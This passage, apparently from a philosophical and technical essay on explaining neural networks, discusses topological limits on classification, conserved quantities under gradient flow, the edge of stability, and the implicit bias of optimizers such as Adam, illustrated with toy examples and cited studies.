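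Rabiza also generalises from the example to a rule that n-dimensional data need n + 1 units, but the number needed depends on how the classes are arranged. If A ran from 0 to 1/3 and B from 2/3 to 1, one unit would be enough. The rule holds in Olah's two-dimensional example because A is a disc and B is a ring around it. A layer with two smooth monotone units and invertible weights bends the plane without tearing it, so the disc stays inside the ring and no straight line separates them. If the weights aren't invertible, the layer flattens the plane onto a line or a point, and the classes overlap. With a third unit, the network can lift the disc out of the plane of the ring.

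The type of unit matters as much as the number. A unit that squares its input separates the one-dimensional classes at once, because A then gives at most 1/9 and B at least 4/9. Squaring also works for the disc and the ring, since x² + y² is below 1/9 on the disc and above 4/9 on the ring. A network can even keep its monotone units if it has skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With ReLU, the common function that replaces negative totals with zero,

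x + 2 ReLU(−x) = |x|

With this output, A gives at most 1/3 and B at least 2/3. The failure is therefore fully explained by the network having one monotone unit per layer and no skip connections. This explanation holds for any depth, optimizer, starting weights or length of training, but it doesn't apply to the many modern networks that have skip connections.

### Linked rings

Ren and Lim (2026) extend and test Olah's argument in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. Their main example is two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space, like links of a chain, with one class on each ring. The linking number counts how many times one ring winds through the other. It is 1 or −1 for these rings, depending on the directions assigned to them, and 0 for any two rings on opposite sides of a plane. A network that separates the classes with a plane in its last step must therefore bring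 the linking number to 0 first.

A network with three monotone units per layer and no skip connections can't do this. Multiplying by an invertible weight matrix may mirror the rings, but they stay linked. Multiplying by weights that flatten space makes the rings cross, and the network can't separate the classes where they meet. An increasing activation function can't reverse the order of points along any coordinate. If it doesn't make the rings touch, every point could slide to its new position without the rings ever meeting, so they stay linked. A decreasing function also reflects the rings, which doesn't unlink them.

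The size of the linking number is an invariant property, like the number of pieces minus the number of snaps when breaking a chocolate bar. It stays the same from layer to layer, for any weights, as long as the rings don't touch. The proof covers ReLU units, which Olah's doesn't, and linked shapes in higher dimensions. With a fourth unit per layer, the network can unlink the rings.

The result also qualifies an earlier finding about depth. According to *Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), data with a more complex topology need more layers, and ReLU networks simplify that topology faster than networks with smooth sigmoid units. Topology there meant the number of pieces and holes in the data. ReLU layers can merge pieces and fill holes, but no number of layers can unlink two rings without extra width or skip connections.

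Ren and Lim trained networks with three units per layer on 6,000 points scattered around the two rings, using 30 random starts for each design. They compared ReLU with GELU, a function that dips before it rises and so isn't monotone, and also tested ReLU with skip connections. These are the results for eight layers:

| Network | Best run | Average run |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.6% | 63.1% |
| GELU | 100% | 91.1% |
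| ReLU with skip connections | 100% | 97.5% |

The theorem explains why no plain ReLU network reached 100%, but not why the best ones stopped near 93%. In a similar experiment with two linked spheres in five dimensions, the best ReLU network got 98.6% right, because the region where the classes are entangled is small. The theorem can't explain why the average ReLU network with 20 layers did no better than guessing, since the rings are linked in the same way whether the network has three layers or 20. Ren and Lim attribute that decline to the difficulty of training deep, narrow networks. The average GELU run fell short of 100% even though a perfect solution existed.

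Ren and Lim also looked for links, or interlocked loops, in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They reduced each image to three numbers before searching. Their method usually found links between deer and dogs but seldom between frogs and ships. In networks without skip connections, the best non-monotone function beat the best monotone one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, but by only 0.1 on frogs and ships. The advantage disappeared once the networks had skip connections, as the theory predicts. Still, they call this evidence correlational. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, and loops that are linked in a three-dimensional summary need not be linked in the full data. Deer and dogs also look alike, which would make them hard to tell apart even without links.

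### Shape and accuracy in trained networks

Most of the studies Rabiza reviews try to explain why some networks perform better than others, and their evidence is weaker. In 2019, Stier and Granitzer turned 10,000 random graphs, each with between 50 and 500 nodes, into network architectures and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy was higher in networks whose nodes varied more in eccentricity, which is the number of steps from a node to the one furthest from it. Such networks have a mixture of short and long paths.

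Rabiza accepts this as an explanation because there is a plausible reason for the correlation. Short paths help the training signal reach early layers, and long paths allow more stages of processing. These are good reasons to expect an effect, but a better test would vary the mix of paths while keeping the number of nodes and connections the same.

Gabrielsson and Carlsson did intervene, also in 2019. They studied image classifiers whose first layer consists of filters, small grids of weights that the network slides across the picture. After training, the filters typically formed a circle, because they detected edges at different angles and rotating an edge eventually brings it back to where it started. Networks with a clearer circle tended to do better on new data.

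They then trained three versions of the same network on handwritten digits: one with its filters fixed in an ideal circle, one with them fixed at random values, and one that learned them. On a second dataset, of street photographs of house numbers, the version with the circle was substantially more accurate than either of the others. Rabiza considers this one of the clearest cases in the literature, but notes that nobody tested the effect of removing a circle that a network has already learned. Such a test would be hard to interpret, because deleting the filters for some range of angles would break the circle but also make the network worse at detecting edges at those angles. The benefit may come from having good edge detectors at every angle, in which case the circle is a by-product.

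In 2020, Corneanu and colleagues predicted how accurate image classifiers would be on new pictures without using any new pictures. They measured which units tended to be active together, treated the result as a shape and counted the holes that persisted across scales. Their predictions had errors of between 4.6% and 8.45%. This may be useful to an engineer with no spare data, but predicting accuracy doesn't explain it. The researchers didn't change the holes to see whether accuracy changed too.

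Purvine and colleagues (2023) compared the layers of image classifiers over 100 training runs. Their topological measure of the distance between layers stayed the same when they changed the random starting weights, but it varied with layer depth and architecture. As they added noise to the images, the topological structure broke down and accuracy fell. This doesn't show that the structure produces the accuracy, because noise could damage each separately.

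Rabiza concedes most of this. He says many of the studies show correlations and are best regarded as "candidate explanations". Part of the difficulty is that topological properties belong to the network or the data as a whole, so changing one usually changes several other things.

Newer work on graph neural networks has better evidence. These networks make predictions about things that are connected to one another, such as people and their friends. Suppose one predicts that a player will take up basketball, and the player belongs to a close group of friends who play ball games. A method called CF-GNNExplainer (2022) searches for the smallest set of connections whose removal changes the prediction, then runs the network without them to check. COMBINEX (2025) and XPlore (2026) can also change facts about the people. These tests establish counterfactual dependence, but only for one prediction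 at a time. They explain why the network made this prediction about this player, but not why networks trained on such data rely on groups of friends.

Olah has become less hopeful about topology. In an online discussion of the post *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), he wrote that in a decade of trying to understand networks he hadn't made much progress with topology, and that he'd had more success with circuits, a form of mechanistic explanation.

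### Are these just coarse mechanisms?

Some philosophers think that topological explanations are mechanistic, because mechanistic explanations already cover how parts are organised, including the pattern of connections in a network. On this view, "it has one monotone unit per layer" is a mechanistic explanation with most of the detail left out. Rabiza admits that in Olah's example the topology and the causal structure coincide.

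He replies that some explanations are mechanistic, some are topological and some are mixed, and that they suit different questions. An explanation counts as topological if the topological property is what makes the difference, even if the explanation also mentions parts and causes.

Olah's example supports him. Suppose one trained network puts its threshold at x = 1/2. It classifies A and the right-hand part of B correctly but gets the left-hand part of B wrong. Another puts its threshold at −1/2 and gets the right-hand part of B wrong. We need each network's weights to explain which mistakes it makes. But the argument from monotone units shows that a third network would fail as well, which the weights of these two can't show.

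The circle of filters is a better case for the mechanists. The filters are parts of the network, each has a recognisable function, and those functions may explain the improvement without the circle. To show that the circle itself matters, Gabrielsson and Carlsson would need to compare sets of filters that detect edges equally well, only some of which form a circle. It isn't clear that such sets exist.

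## What stays constant while a network trains, and what breaks it?

Some quantities stay constant as a network trains, unlike the linking number of two rings, which stays constant from one layer to the next. The quantities conserved in training exist because different weights can compute the same function. A network with only two weights is enough to show how.

### Two weights

The network multiplies its input x by one weight, b, and then by another, a, so its output is abx. It trains on a single example with input 1 and target 2, and the loss is ½(ab − 2)². Every pair of weights whose product is 2 has zero loss, so the minima form a curve, or valley.

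Let g = ab − 2 be the error. The slope of the loss is gb for the weight a and ga for the weight b. Under gradient flow, with its infinitely small steps, the weights change at the rates

da/dt = −gb and db/dt = −ga

so a² − b² changes at the rate

2a(−gb) − 2b(−ga) = 0

Therefore a² − b² has the same value at the end of training as at the start. If training starts from a = 1 and b = 0, that value is 1, and training ends near (1.60, 1.25), where ab = 2 and a² − b² is still 1. If it starts from (3, 0), the value is 9, and training ends near (3.07, 0.65). Both networks double their input, but with different weights, and we can work out those weights without following the path of training.

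Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant because of a symmetry. Multiplying a by any positive number and dividing b by the same number leaves the output, and so the loss, unchanged. The gradient of the loss therefore has no component in the direction of this rescaling, and gradient flow always moves at right angles to it. The rescaling direction is also the one in which a² − b² increases fastest, so a² − b² doesn't change. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, compare this to Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities in physics, such as energy, from symmetries.

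Some symmetries don't give a conserved quantity. Swapping two hidden units leaves the output unchanged, but the swap can't be made gradually, so it gives no direction for training to move at right angles to. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) explain in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* that a gradual symmetry gives a conserved quantity only if its direction is, at every point, the direction of steepest increase of some function. Rotating the hidden activations of a linear network, for example, fails this condition.

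The calculation didn't use the target of 2 and would work for any other training data. In Lange's terms, a² − b² therefore stays constant because of a constraint, not a coincidence.

### Larger networks

Andrew Saxe and colleagues (2013) and Simon Du and colleagues (2018) found similar laws for networks with linear and ReLU layers. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. For each unit, the sum of the squared outgoing weights minus the sum of the squared incoming weights therefore stays constant under gradient flow. If a unit has incoming weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and one outgoing weight of 1, the difference is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and it stays at 0.75 as the weights change.

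The table lists the main cases. Attention compares words using a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, then passes information between them using a value matrix V and an output matrix O.

| Part of the network | Change that leaves the output the same | Constant under gradient flow |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers, U after Vᵀ | Transform the hidden activations and undo it in the next layer | UᵀU − VᵀV |
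| ReLU unit | Multiply incoming weights by c, divide outgoing weights by c | Squared outgoing weights minus squared incoming weights |
| Weights before batch normalisation | Multiply all of them by c | Sum of their squares |
| Final layer giving class probabilities | Add the same number to every class's weight for one feature | Sum of those weights over the classes |
| One attention head | Transform the queries and undo it in the keys; likewise for V and O | QQᵀ − KKᵀ and VVᵀ − OOᵀ |

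Batch normalisation divides a unit's total input by how much that total varies across a batch of examples, so the overall size of the incoming weights doesn't affect the output. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) points out that it does affect learning. If the weights are twice as large, the gradient is half as large, so a step changes the direction of the weights by only about a quarter of the angle.

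*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) proved that shallow linear and ReLU networks have no independent conserved quantities beyond the known ones. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, proved the same for a single attention head and for convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. They also proved that adding a skip connection to a block of layers doesn't change its conservation laws. The laws are more robust in this respect than the topological obstacles to separating linked rings, which skip connections remove. But no conservation law relates the last layer of one such block to the first layer of the next.

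Whether a layer has conserved quantities depends partly on its activation function. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved that layers with GELU or SiLU, two smooth alternatives to ReLU, have none. Doubling the input to GELU doesn't double its output, so the rescaling symmetry of ReLU layers is lost. SwiGLU, which many recent language models use, multiplies a SiLU branch by a linear one. Scaling up the linear branch's weights and scaling down the outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so each unit has a conserved quantity.

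Tran and colleagues also completed the list of conserved quantities for attention with several heads. Rotary encoding, a common way to represent word order in a language model, rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which leaves fewer conserved quantities. Neither paper's theory covers the normalisation layers inside transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, so a complete language model may not obey all the conservation laws of its parts.

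### Finite steps

Real training takes finite steps. In the two-weight network, an update with learning rate η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga. The new value of a² − b² is exactly

(1 − η²g²)(a² − b²)

In a run from (1, 0), a² − b² starts at 1 and ends at about 0.987 with η = 0.01, or about 0.60 with η = 0.25. Halving a small learning rate cuts the change per update to a quarter but requires about twice as many updates, so the total change roughly halves.

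Marcotte and colleagues derived a similar limit on the drift for larger networks and tested it on ResNet-18, an image classifier. They trained ten networks at each of several learning rates between 0.001 and 0.005, and the drift grew with the square of the learning rate, as predicted. However, each run lasted only 50 updates, and the limit grows with every update. Tran and colleagues found the same scaling in image and language transformers.

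Kunin and colleagues predicted the drift itself by adding a correction for finite steps to gradient flow. Their formulas matched measurements on VGG-16, another image classifier. *Toward Equation of Motion for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) argues that Kunin and colleagues kept only the first correction, didn't estimate the remaining error and made an overly optimistic assumption about the slopes. It generalises their result to corrections of every order.

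In the two-weight network, finite steps shrink the imbalance as long as ηg stays between −√2 and √2. *The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) derives the same formula with a target of 1, but also studies a hidden unit that feeds several outputs, where each update adds a second term that can make the imbalance larger.

### Weight decay, noise, momentum and Adam

Adding a weight-decay penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) to the loss makes a² − b² decay exponentially at rate 2λ under gradient flow. With λ = 0.01, it halves about every 35 units of time. Runs from (1, 0) and (3, 0) both end at a = b = √(2 − λ), or about 1.41. The final weights no longer depend on the starting weights, so an equilibrium explanation replaces the invariant one.

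After 10 units of time, however, 82% of the initial imbalance remains, so anyone explaining the weights at that point has to mention where they started. Marcotte and colleagues prove more generally that each quantity conserved without weight decay has a counterpart that is conserved with weight decay and also depends on time. In this example, the counterpart is e^(2λt)(a² − b²).

Noise from training on random batches doesn't break the law by itself. With infinitely small steps, the law would hold even if the data changed at every step, because it holds for any data. But with finite steps, noise matters because it keeps the error away from zero. If the target in the two-weight network varies randomly around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and η = 0.1, then g² averages at least 0.25 once the network has learned. Each update multiplies a² − b² by 0.9975 or less on average, so the difference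 halves within about 280 updates and keeps shrinking. Hofmann finds the same movement towards balance under random targets.

Momentum, which makes each update depend partly on earlier ones, breaks the conservation of a² − b² even with infinitely small steps. If training starts at rest from (a, b) = (3, 0), b at first moves faster than a, and a² − b² falls. In *Keep the Momentum* (2024), Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré find that training with momentum has its own conserved quantities, but usually fewer than training without it, and that these depend on time and on how fast the weights are moving.

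Marcotte and colleagues study a simplified version of Adam in which every weight moves at the same speed, in a direction set only by the sign of its slope. In the two-weight network, this keeps |a| − |b| constant instead of a² − b². A run from (1, 0) ends at (2, 1), and one from (3, 0) ends near (3.56, 0.56). The value of a² − b² rises from 1 to 3 in the first run and from 9 to about 12.4 in the second, whereas ordinary gradient descent with small steps would have reduced it slightly. For larger linear and attention layers, they searched numerically and found no conserved quantity under this version of Adam.

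Smaller steps don't solve this for Adam. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies fine-tuning that trains only two thin matrices. With step size η, an ordinary gradient step changes the conserved quantity in proportion to η², while an Adam step changes it in proportion to η. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps needed, so the total drift with Adam stays about the same.

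AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that is commonly used for large networks, can also undermine equilibrium explanations because it doesn't always settle. *On the Convergence of Continuous-Time AdamW* (Wang and Ning, 2026) proves that the continuous-time version can keep moving forever, even when the loss is smooth and strictly convex and has a single minimum. So a proof that a loss has only one minimum isn't enough to show that AdamW will stop there. The paper's example needs a minimum where the curvature is zero in two directions. Training does settle when the minima are isolated points with at most one such direction.

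### The edge of stability

Finite steps also limit where training can end. Suppose the weights are a small distance z from a minimum along the most sharply curved direction. The loss exceeds its minimum by about ½Sz², where S is the sharpness, and an update with learning rate η changes z to (1 − ηS)z. The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηS is between −1 and 1, so S must be less than 2/η. Above that, each update jumps across the minimum and lands further away on the other side. The toy weight with the loss (w − 3)² has a sharpness of 2, so it converges only at learning rates below 1, which is why it diverged at 1.1.

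At a minimum of the two-weight network, the sharpness is a² + b². It is 4.12 at (1.60, 1.25) and 9.85 at (3.07, 0.65). With η = 0.25, the sharpness limit for stability is 8, so gradient descent can settle at the first point but not at the second. At the second point, each update would multiply a small error by −1.46.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks using full-batch gradient descent, in which every update uses all the examples. The sharpness rose until it reached the limit of 2/η, and then hovered there. The loss went up and down over short periods but kept falling over longer ones.

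When the experimenters lowered the learning rate partway through a run, the sharpness rose again and stopped at the new, higher limit. This intervention is good evidence that the sharpness depends counterfactually on the learning rate.

It is less clear why the sharpness rises. In the two-weight network, the sharpness goes from 2.56 at (1, 0) to 4.12 at the end of training simply because the weights grow. Hofmann says this model doesn't explain the slow rise in real networks.

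### How oscillation lowers the sharpness

Self-stabilisation, as Alex Damian and colleagues called it, better explains why the sharpness stops rising. Once S passes 2/η, the weights start to jump back and forth across the valley, and the jumps grow. Being a distance z from the bottom adds about ½Sz² to the loss. Gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving the weights along the valley to where S is smaller, and larger jumps push them that way more strongly. Eventually S falls below 2/η, and the jumps shrink. If learning then raises the sharpness again, the cycle repeats.

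In 2025, Cohen, Damian and colleagues proposed the central flow, an equation for the path that training follows once the oscillations are averaged out. When only one direction oscillates, the average change per update is

−η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

where ∇L is the slope of the loss, ∇S is the slope of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The value of σ² is whatever is needed to hold S at 2/η. Below the limit σ² is zero, and the equation becomes gradient flow.

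Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis used the central flow to work out what happens to the conserved quantities. In the two-weight network, the oscillations always move a² − b² towards zero. But they can die out before it gets there, after which it stays where it is. For a target y, training can settle only if

|a² − b²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − y²)

With y = 2 and η = 0.25, the right-hand side is about 6.93. In three runs with a target of 1 and learning rates of 0.90 to 0.96, the final imbalance almost exactly equaled the formula's upper bound.

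Hofmann follows each update instead of the average and finds that training overshoots slightly. By his formula, if our network starts close to the valley with a sharpness of 8.2 and η = 0.25, it should settle at a sharpness of about 7.8.

The results for larger networks are more limited. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis studied a small linear network with three independent conserved quantities, and all three drifted, although only one direction was oscillating. In a small ReLU network, their formula applied only until the oscillation first switched a unit on or off, which took fewer than ten updates. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (Medeiros, 2026) also gives a formula for the drift in deeper ReLU networks, but the formula works below the edge of stability and not at it.

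### Three updates from (3, 0)

A run from (3, 0) with η = 0.25 is much more violent than the slow hovering in Cohen's experiments, because it starts beyond the limit with a large error.

| Updates | a | b | Output | Loss | a² − b² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 3.13 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 2.06 | −0.38 | −0.77 | 3.85 | 4.11 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 1.06 | 1.90 | 0.005 | 2.14 |

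The loss rises twice and then falls to nearly zero. The weights converge near (1.83, 1.10), where the sharpness is 4.53. Gradient flow would have taken them to (3.07, 0.65), so using the conservation law to explain the final weights would give badly wrong values.

The limit of 8 explains why training didn't end at (3.07, 0.65), but not why it ended so far below 8. Many simple models end well below the limit, while real networks tend to finish just under it. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple function for which training also tends to finish just under the limit.

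The same run would fail if the hidden unit were a ReLU. If it starts from (3, 0.01), the unit is on at first, but the second update makes b negative and switches it off. Its output and both slopes are then zero, so training can never switch it back on. Hofmann describes this failure in a similar model. Under gradient flow, the linear and ReLU networks would follow the same path from (3, 0.01), because b would never become negative.

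At learning rates above 0.5, no minimum of the two-weight network is stable, since even the flattest one, at a = b = √2, has a sharpness of 4. By Hofmann's formulas, a balanced run with η = 0.55 ends up alternating forever between weights of about 1.15 and 1.58, with outputs of 1.33 and 2.49. Explaining the network's output then requires knowing whether training stopped after an odd or an even number of updates.

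### Can sharpness explain anything if the function doesn't change?

Many researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima do better on new data than networks at sharp ones. In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected that sharpness can change while the function the network computes stays the same. In the two-weight network, the weights (1.60, 1.25) and (3.07, 0.65) both double every input, so they must do equally well on new data, but their sharpness is 4.12 and 9.85 respectively. The weights (200, 0.01) also double every input, and their sharpness is about 40,000.

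This means sharpness alone can't explain how well a network does on new data. The objection relies on the same rescaling symmetry as the conservation laws, so it doesn't apply in the same form to GELU layers, but attention still has the symmetry.

A common reply is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. If we increase a by 1%, the output increases by 1%, whether a is 1.60 or 3.07. A measure based on percentage changes gives the same result for both networks, so Dinh's examples don't count against it. Only experiments can show whether it predicts performance on new data.

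Another reply is that training isn't equally likely to reach every set of weights that computes a given function. No ordinary starting point leads to (200, 0.01), and large learning rates exclude the sharpest minima. Sharpness might therefore still correlate with performance among the networks that training produces, but the correlation could disappear with a different optimizer or scale of starting weights.

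I think the best reply is to consider the flattest weights that compute a given function. A two-weight network that multiplies its input by a positive number m has a sharpness of at least 2m, however we rescale its weights. If the target were 5 instead of 2, every minimum would have a sharpness of at least 10, and gradient descent with η = 0.25 couldn't settle at any of them. So a limit on sharpness can rule out some functions, even though sharpness doesn't determine the function.

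### Weights and behaviour

The conserved quantity a² − b² explains why one network has the weights (3.07, 0.65) and the other (1.60, 1.25), provided that training was close to gradient flow. Both networks double their input because the target was 2. They would have done so with any other value of a² − b², so the conserved quantity fails the test of counterfactual dependence as an explanation of the doubling.

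The difference in weights does affect the networks' later behaviour. If someone adds 0.1 to b, the output for an input of 1 rises by 0.16 in the balanced network and by 0.31 in the other. Near the minimum, gradient flow reduces an error at a rate equal to the sharpness, so the unbalanced network would adapt about 2.4 times as fast if trained further on a slightly different target. Unlike the balanced network, it would also be unstable at η = 0.25. Knowing a² − b² is therefore useful for predicting how a network will respond to fine-tuning or to rounding its weights, even though nobody could detect it from the network's current outputs.

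The 2/η limit is more closely connected to behaviour, because it can prevent training from settling on a function at all, but it depends on the optimizer and learning rate. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) include the edge of stability among the simple empirical laws of a field they call learning mechanics. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect learning mechanics to describe mainly coarse statistics of training.

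In the two-weight network, the single training example determines the function, so the starting weights can affect only how the network computes it. Many functions can fit most real training data, so there the starting weights can also affect which one the network learns.

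## When many solutions fit the data, what decides which one is learned?

Even a model with two weights can fit a single example in infinitely many ways. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has to give 10 for the input (3, 1). The weights (3, 1), (2, 4) and (0, 10) all do this. For a new input, (−1, 2), they give −1, 6 and 20 respectively.

When several solutions fit the data equally well, the training method determines which one is learned. Researchers call a method's tendency to reach one kind of solution its implicit bias. With a squared-error loss, the slope for each weight is the error times that weight's input, so gradient descent can move the weights only along the direction (3, 1). From (0, 0) it ends at (3, 1), the solution with the smallest weights. From (0, 5) it ends at (1.5, 5.5), and the prediction for the new input is 9.5 instead of −1. In general, gradient descent on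 a linear model with squared error ends at the solution nearest to its starting point. The conserved quantity here is w₁ − 3w₂, and unlike a² − b² in the two-weight network, it affects the model's predictions.

### The maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, and the starting point then matters less. For example, a model might answer + when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and − when it is negative, and train on (3, 1), labelled +, and (−3, −1), labelled −. If u is this sum for an example labelled +, and minus the sum for an example labelled −, the logistic loss on that example is ln(1 + e^(−u)). This loss is never zero. Once the model classifies both examples correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow forever. But the model's answers depend only on the direction of the weights, which can settle.

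Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where it settles. Their theorem covers any data that some linear model can classify perfectly. If the learning rate is small enough, gradient descent from any starting point gives

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here t is the number of updates, ρ(t) is a remainder that grows no faster than ln ln t, and ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. This vector defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

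This happens because each example contributes to the update with a strength of about e^(−u), where u is its score. An example with a score of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first example counts about 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the update noticeably. The weights then become a positive combination of those examples, which is what defines the maximum-margin separator. For our pair, the direction of the weights tends to (3, 1).

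*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* shows that the result holds for a large family of losses that fall faster than any inverse power of u, including some that fall more slowly than an exponential. The result fails for losses with heavier tails, such as one that falls like 1/u.

Convergence to the maximum margin is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, where t is the number of updates, but the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only like 1/ln t. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of updates, for example from a thousand to a million, and in that time the loss falls a thousandfold.

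Suppose training on our pair starts from (0, 1), which labels the new point (−1, 2) as +. The limit, (3, 1), labels it −. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent takes about 660 million updates to change the label. So although the starting point doesn't affect the limit, it still explains the label after a million updates.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, which their theorem doesn't strictly cover. Between the 400th and 4,000th pass through the data, the error on held-back images fell from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The theory predicts both changes, because growing weights make the network more confident in its mistakes too. But a fall of 0.2 percentage points in one run is weak evidence that a growing margin improves accuracy.

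### Deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks. Apart from a technical condition that almost every network meets, they assume that:

- the network is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^k for some fixed k
- the loss falls off exponentially, as the logistic loss does
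- at some point in training, the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example has the right label
- training follows gradient flow, or takes small finite steps on a network whose output varies smoothly with its weights

A ReLU network without bias terms is homogeneous of degree k, where k is its number of layers. For example, doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight. Skip connections usually break this property, and so does GELU. ReLU isn't smooth, so for ReLU networks the theorem covers only gradient flow.

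Under these assumptions, a smoothed version of the margin never falls once the network fits the data. Any direction the weights settle towards satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximising the margin. Roughly, this means that no small change to the weights' direction increases the margin to first order. In a linear model, only the maximum-margin separator satisfies these conditions, but in a deep network other solutions can too.

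In a small network with output a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, using only the first input gives the largest margin on our pair and labels (−1, 2) as −. But if a₁ and b₁ start at exactly zero, their slopes are zero and they never move, so training ends with a network that uses only the second input and labels the point +. This solution also satisfies the conditions, even though a tiny change to the starting weights would have avoided it. Lyu and Li also construct a smooth homogeneous function for which the direction never settles and keeps moving round a circle. Their theorem therefore narrows down where training can end, but it doesn't always pick out one function.

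### The same data with another optimizer

Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given Euclidean length. Other measures of length give other methods, and the whole family is called steepest descent. If length means the largest change in any one weight, the best step changes every weight by the full amount allowed, and only the signs of the slopes matter. If length means the sum of the sizes of all the changes, the best step changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

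On our training pair, starting from zero, these methods give the following results:

| Method | Length of a step | Direction of the weights | Label for (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean distance | (3, 1) | − |
| Sign descent | Largest single change | (1, 1) | + |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of the changes | (1, 0) | − |

All three classify the training pair perfectly. Each also reaches the maximum margin if we measure the size of the weights the same way the method measures its steps. For example, if we fix the largest weight at 1, the weights (1, 1) give the training examples a score of 4, while (1, ⅓), which has the direction (3, 1), gives only 3.33. If we instead fix the Euclidean length at 1, the direction (3, 1) gives the higher score, 3.16 compared with 2.83 for (1, 1).

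Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extended Lyu and Li's theorem to every steepest-descent method with infinitely small steps. The equilibrium therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the data. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) found that the step size can also change which solution steepest descent reaches.

The units of the data also affect which solution is learned. If we record the second coordinate in units a tenth of the size, the training input (3, 1) becomes (3, 10) and the new point becomes (−1, 20). Gradient descent then tends to (3, 10), which labels the new point +, although the objects themselves have not changed.

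A test set may not reveal such differences. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that on financial time series, the optimizer determines which function a network learns even when test losses are statistically indistinguishable.

### Adam and Muon

Adam divides a running average of each weight's slope by the square root of a running average of the slope's square. When the slope changes slowly, the result is close to 1 or −1, so theorists use sign descent as an idealised version of Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that for linear classifiers with a learning rate that shrinks towards zero, Adam reaches the same kind of margin as sign descent, measured relative to the largest weight, and does so much faster than gradient descent reaches its own margin.

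Their proof leaves out a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, which the real algorithm adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the slopes shrink until the constant dominates. In our example, with a learning rate of 0.001, Adam starts from zero and reaches weights of about (5, 5) before the constant dominates. It then needs well over 10²⁰ further updates to turn far enough towards (3, 1) to change the label of (−1, 2). The idealised theorem is therefore wrong about the real algorithm's limit, but it is a much better guide than the true limit to any network trained in practice.

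For deep networks, the learning-rate schedule matters more. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result about Adam to smooth homogeneous networks whose learning rate falls quickly. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, then showed that it can fail when the rate falls slowly or stays constant. For a three-layer network, these are their results, again without the small constant:

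| Learning rate after t updates | Margin that Adam favours |
|---|---|
| Falls faster than t^(−0.67) | Relative to the largest weight |
| Falls between t^(−0.67) and t^(−0.17) | The same, provided that the slopes settle into fixed proportions and none becomes negligible |
| Falls more slowly than t^(−0.17), or stays constant | Depends on the course of training |

In the last case, the slopes shrink so fast that the large early ones permanently dominate the running average of squares. The weights' relative step sizes therefore stay fixed at values set early in training, and Adam then acts like gradient descent with a different fixed learning rate for each weight.

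Gronich and Vardi prove that on some datasets, when Adam trains a deep linear network with one unit per layer, changing only the starting weights continuously changes the final direction, so no single measure of the size of the weights can predict where Adam will end. For wider linear networks, they rule out only convex measures, which include the square of every norm.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks to tell odd from even digits in 1,024 images of handwritten digits, using five random starts for each learning-rate schedule. The learning rate that fell fastest gave the largest margin relative to the largest weight, and the constant or nearly constant rates gave the smallest. The order held when they included the small constant and stopped at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰ or after a million steps.

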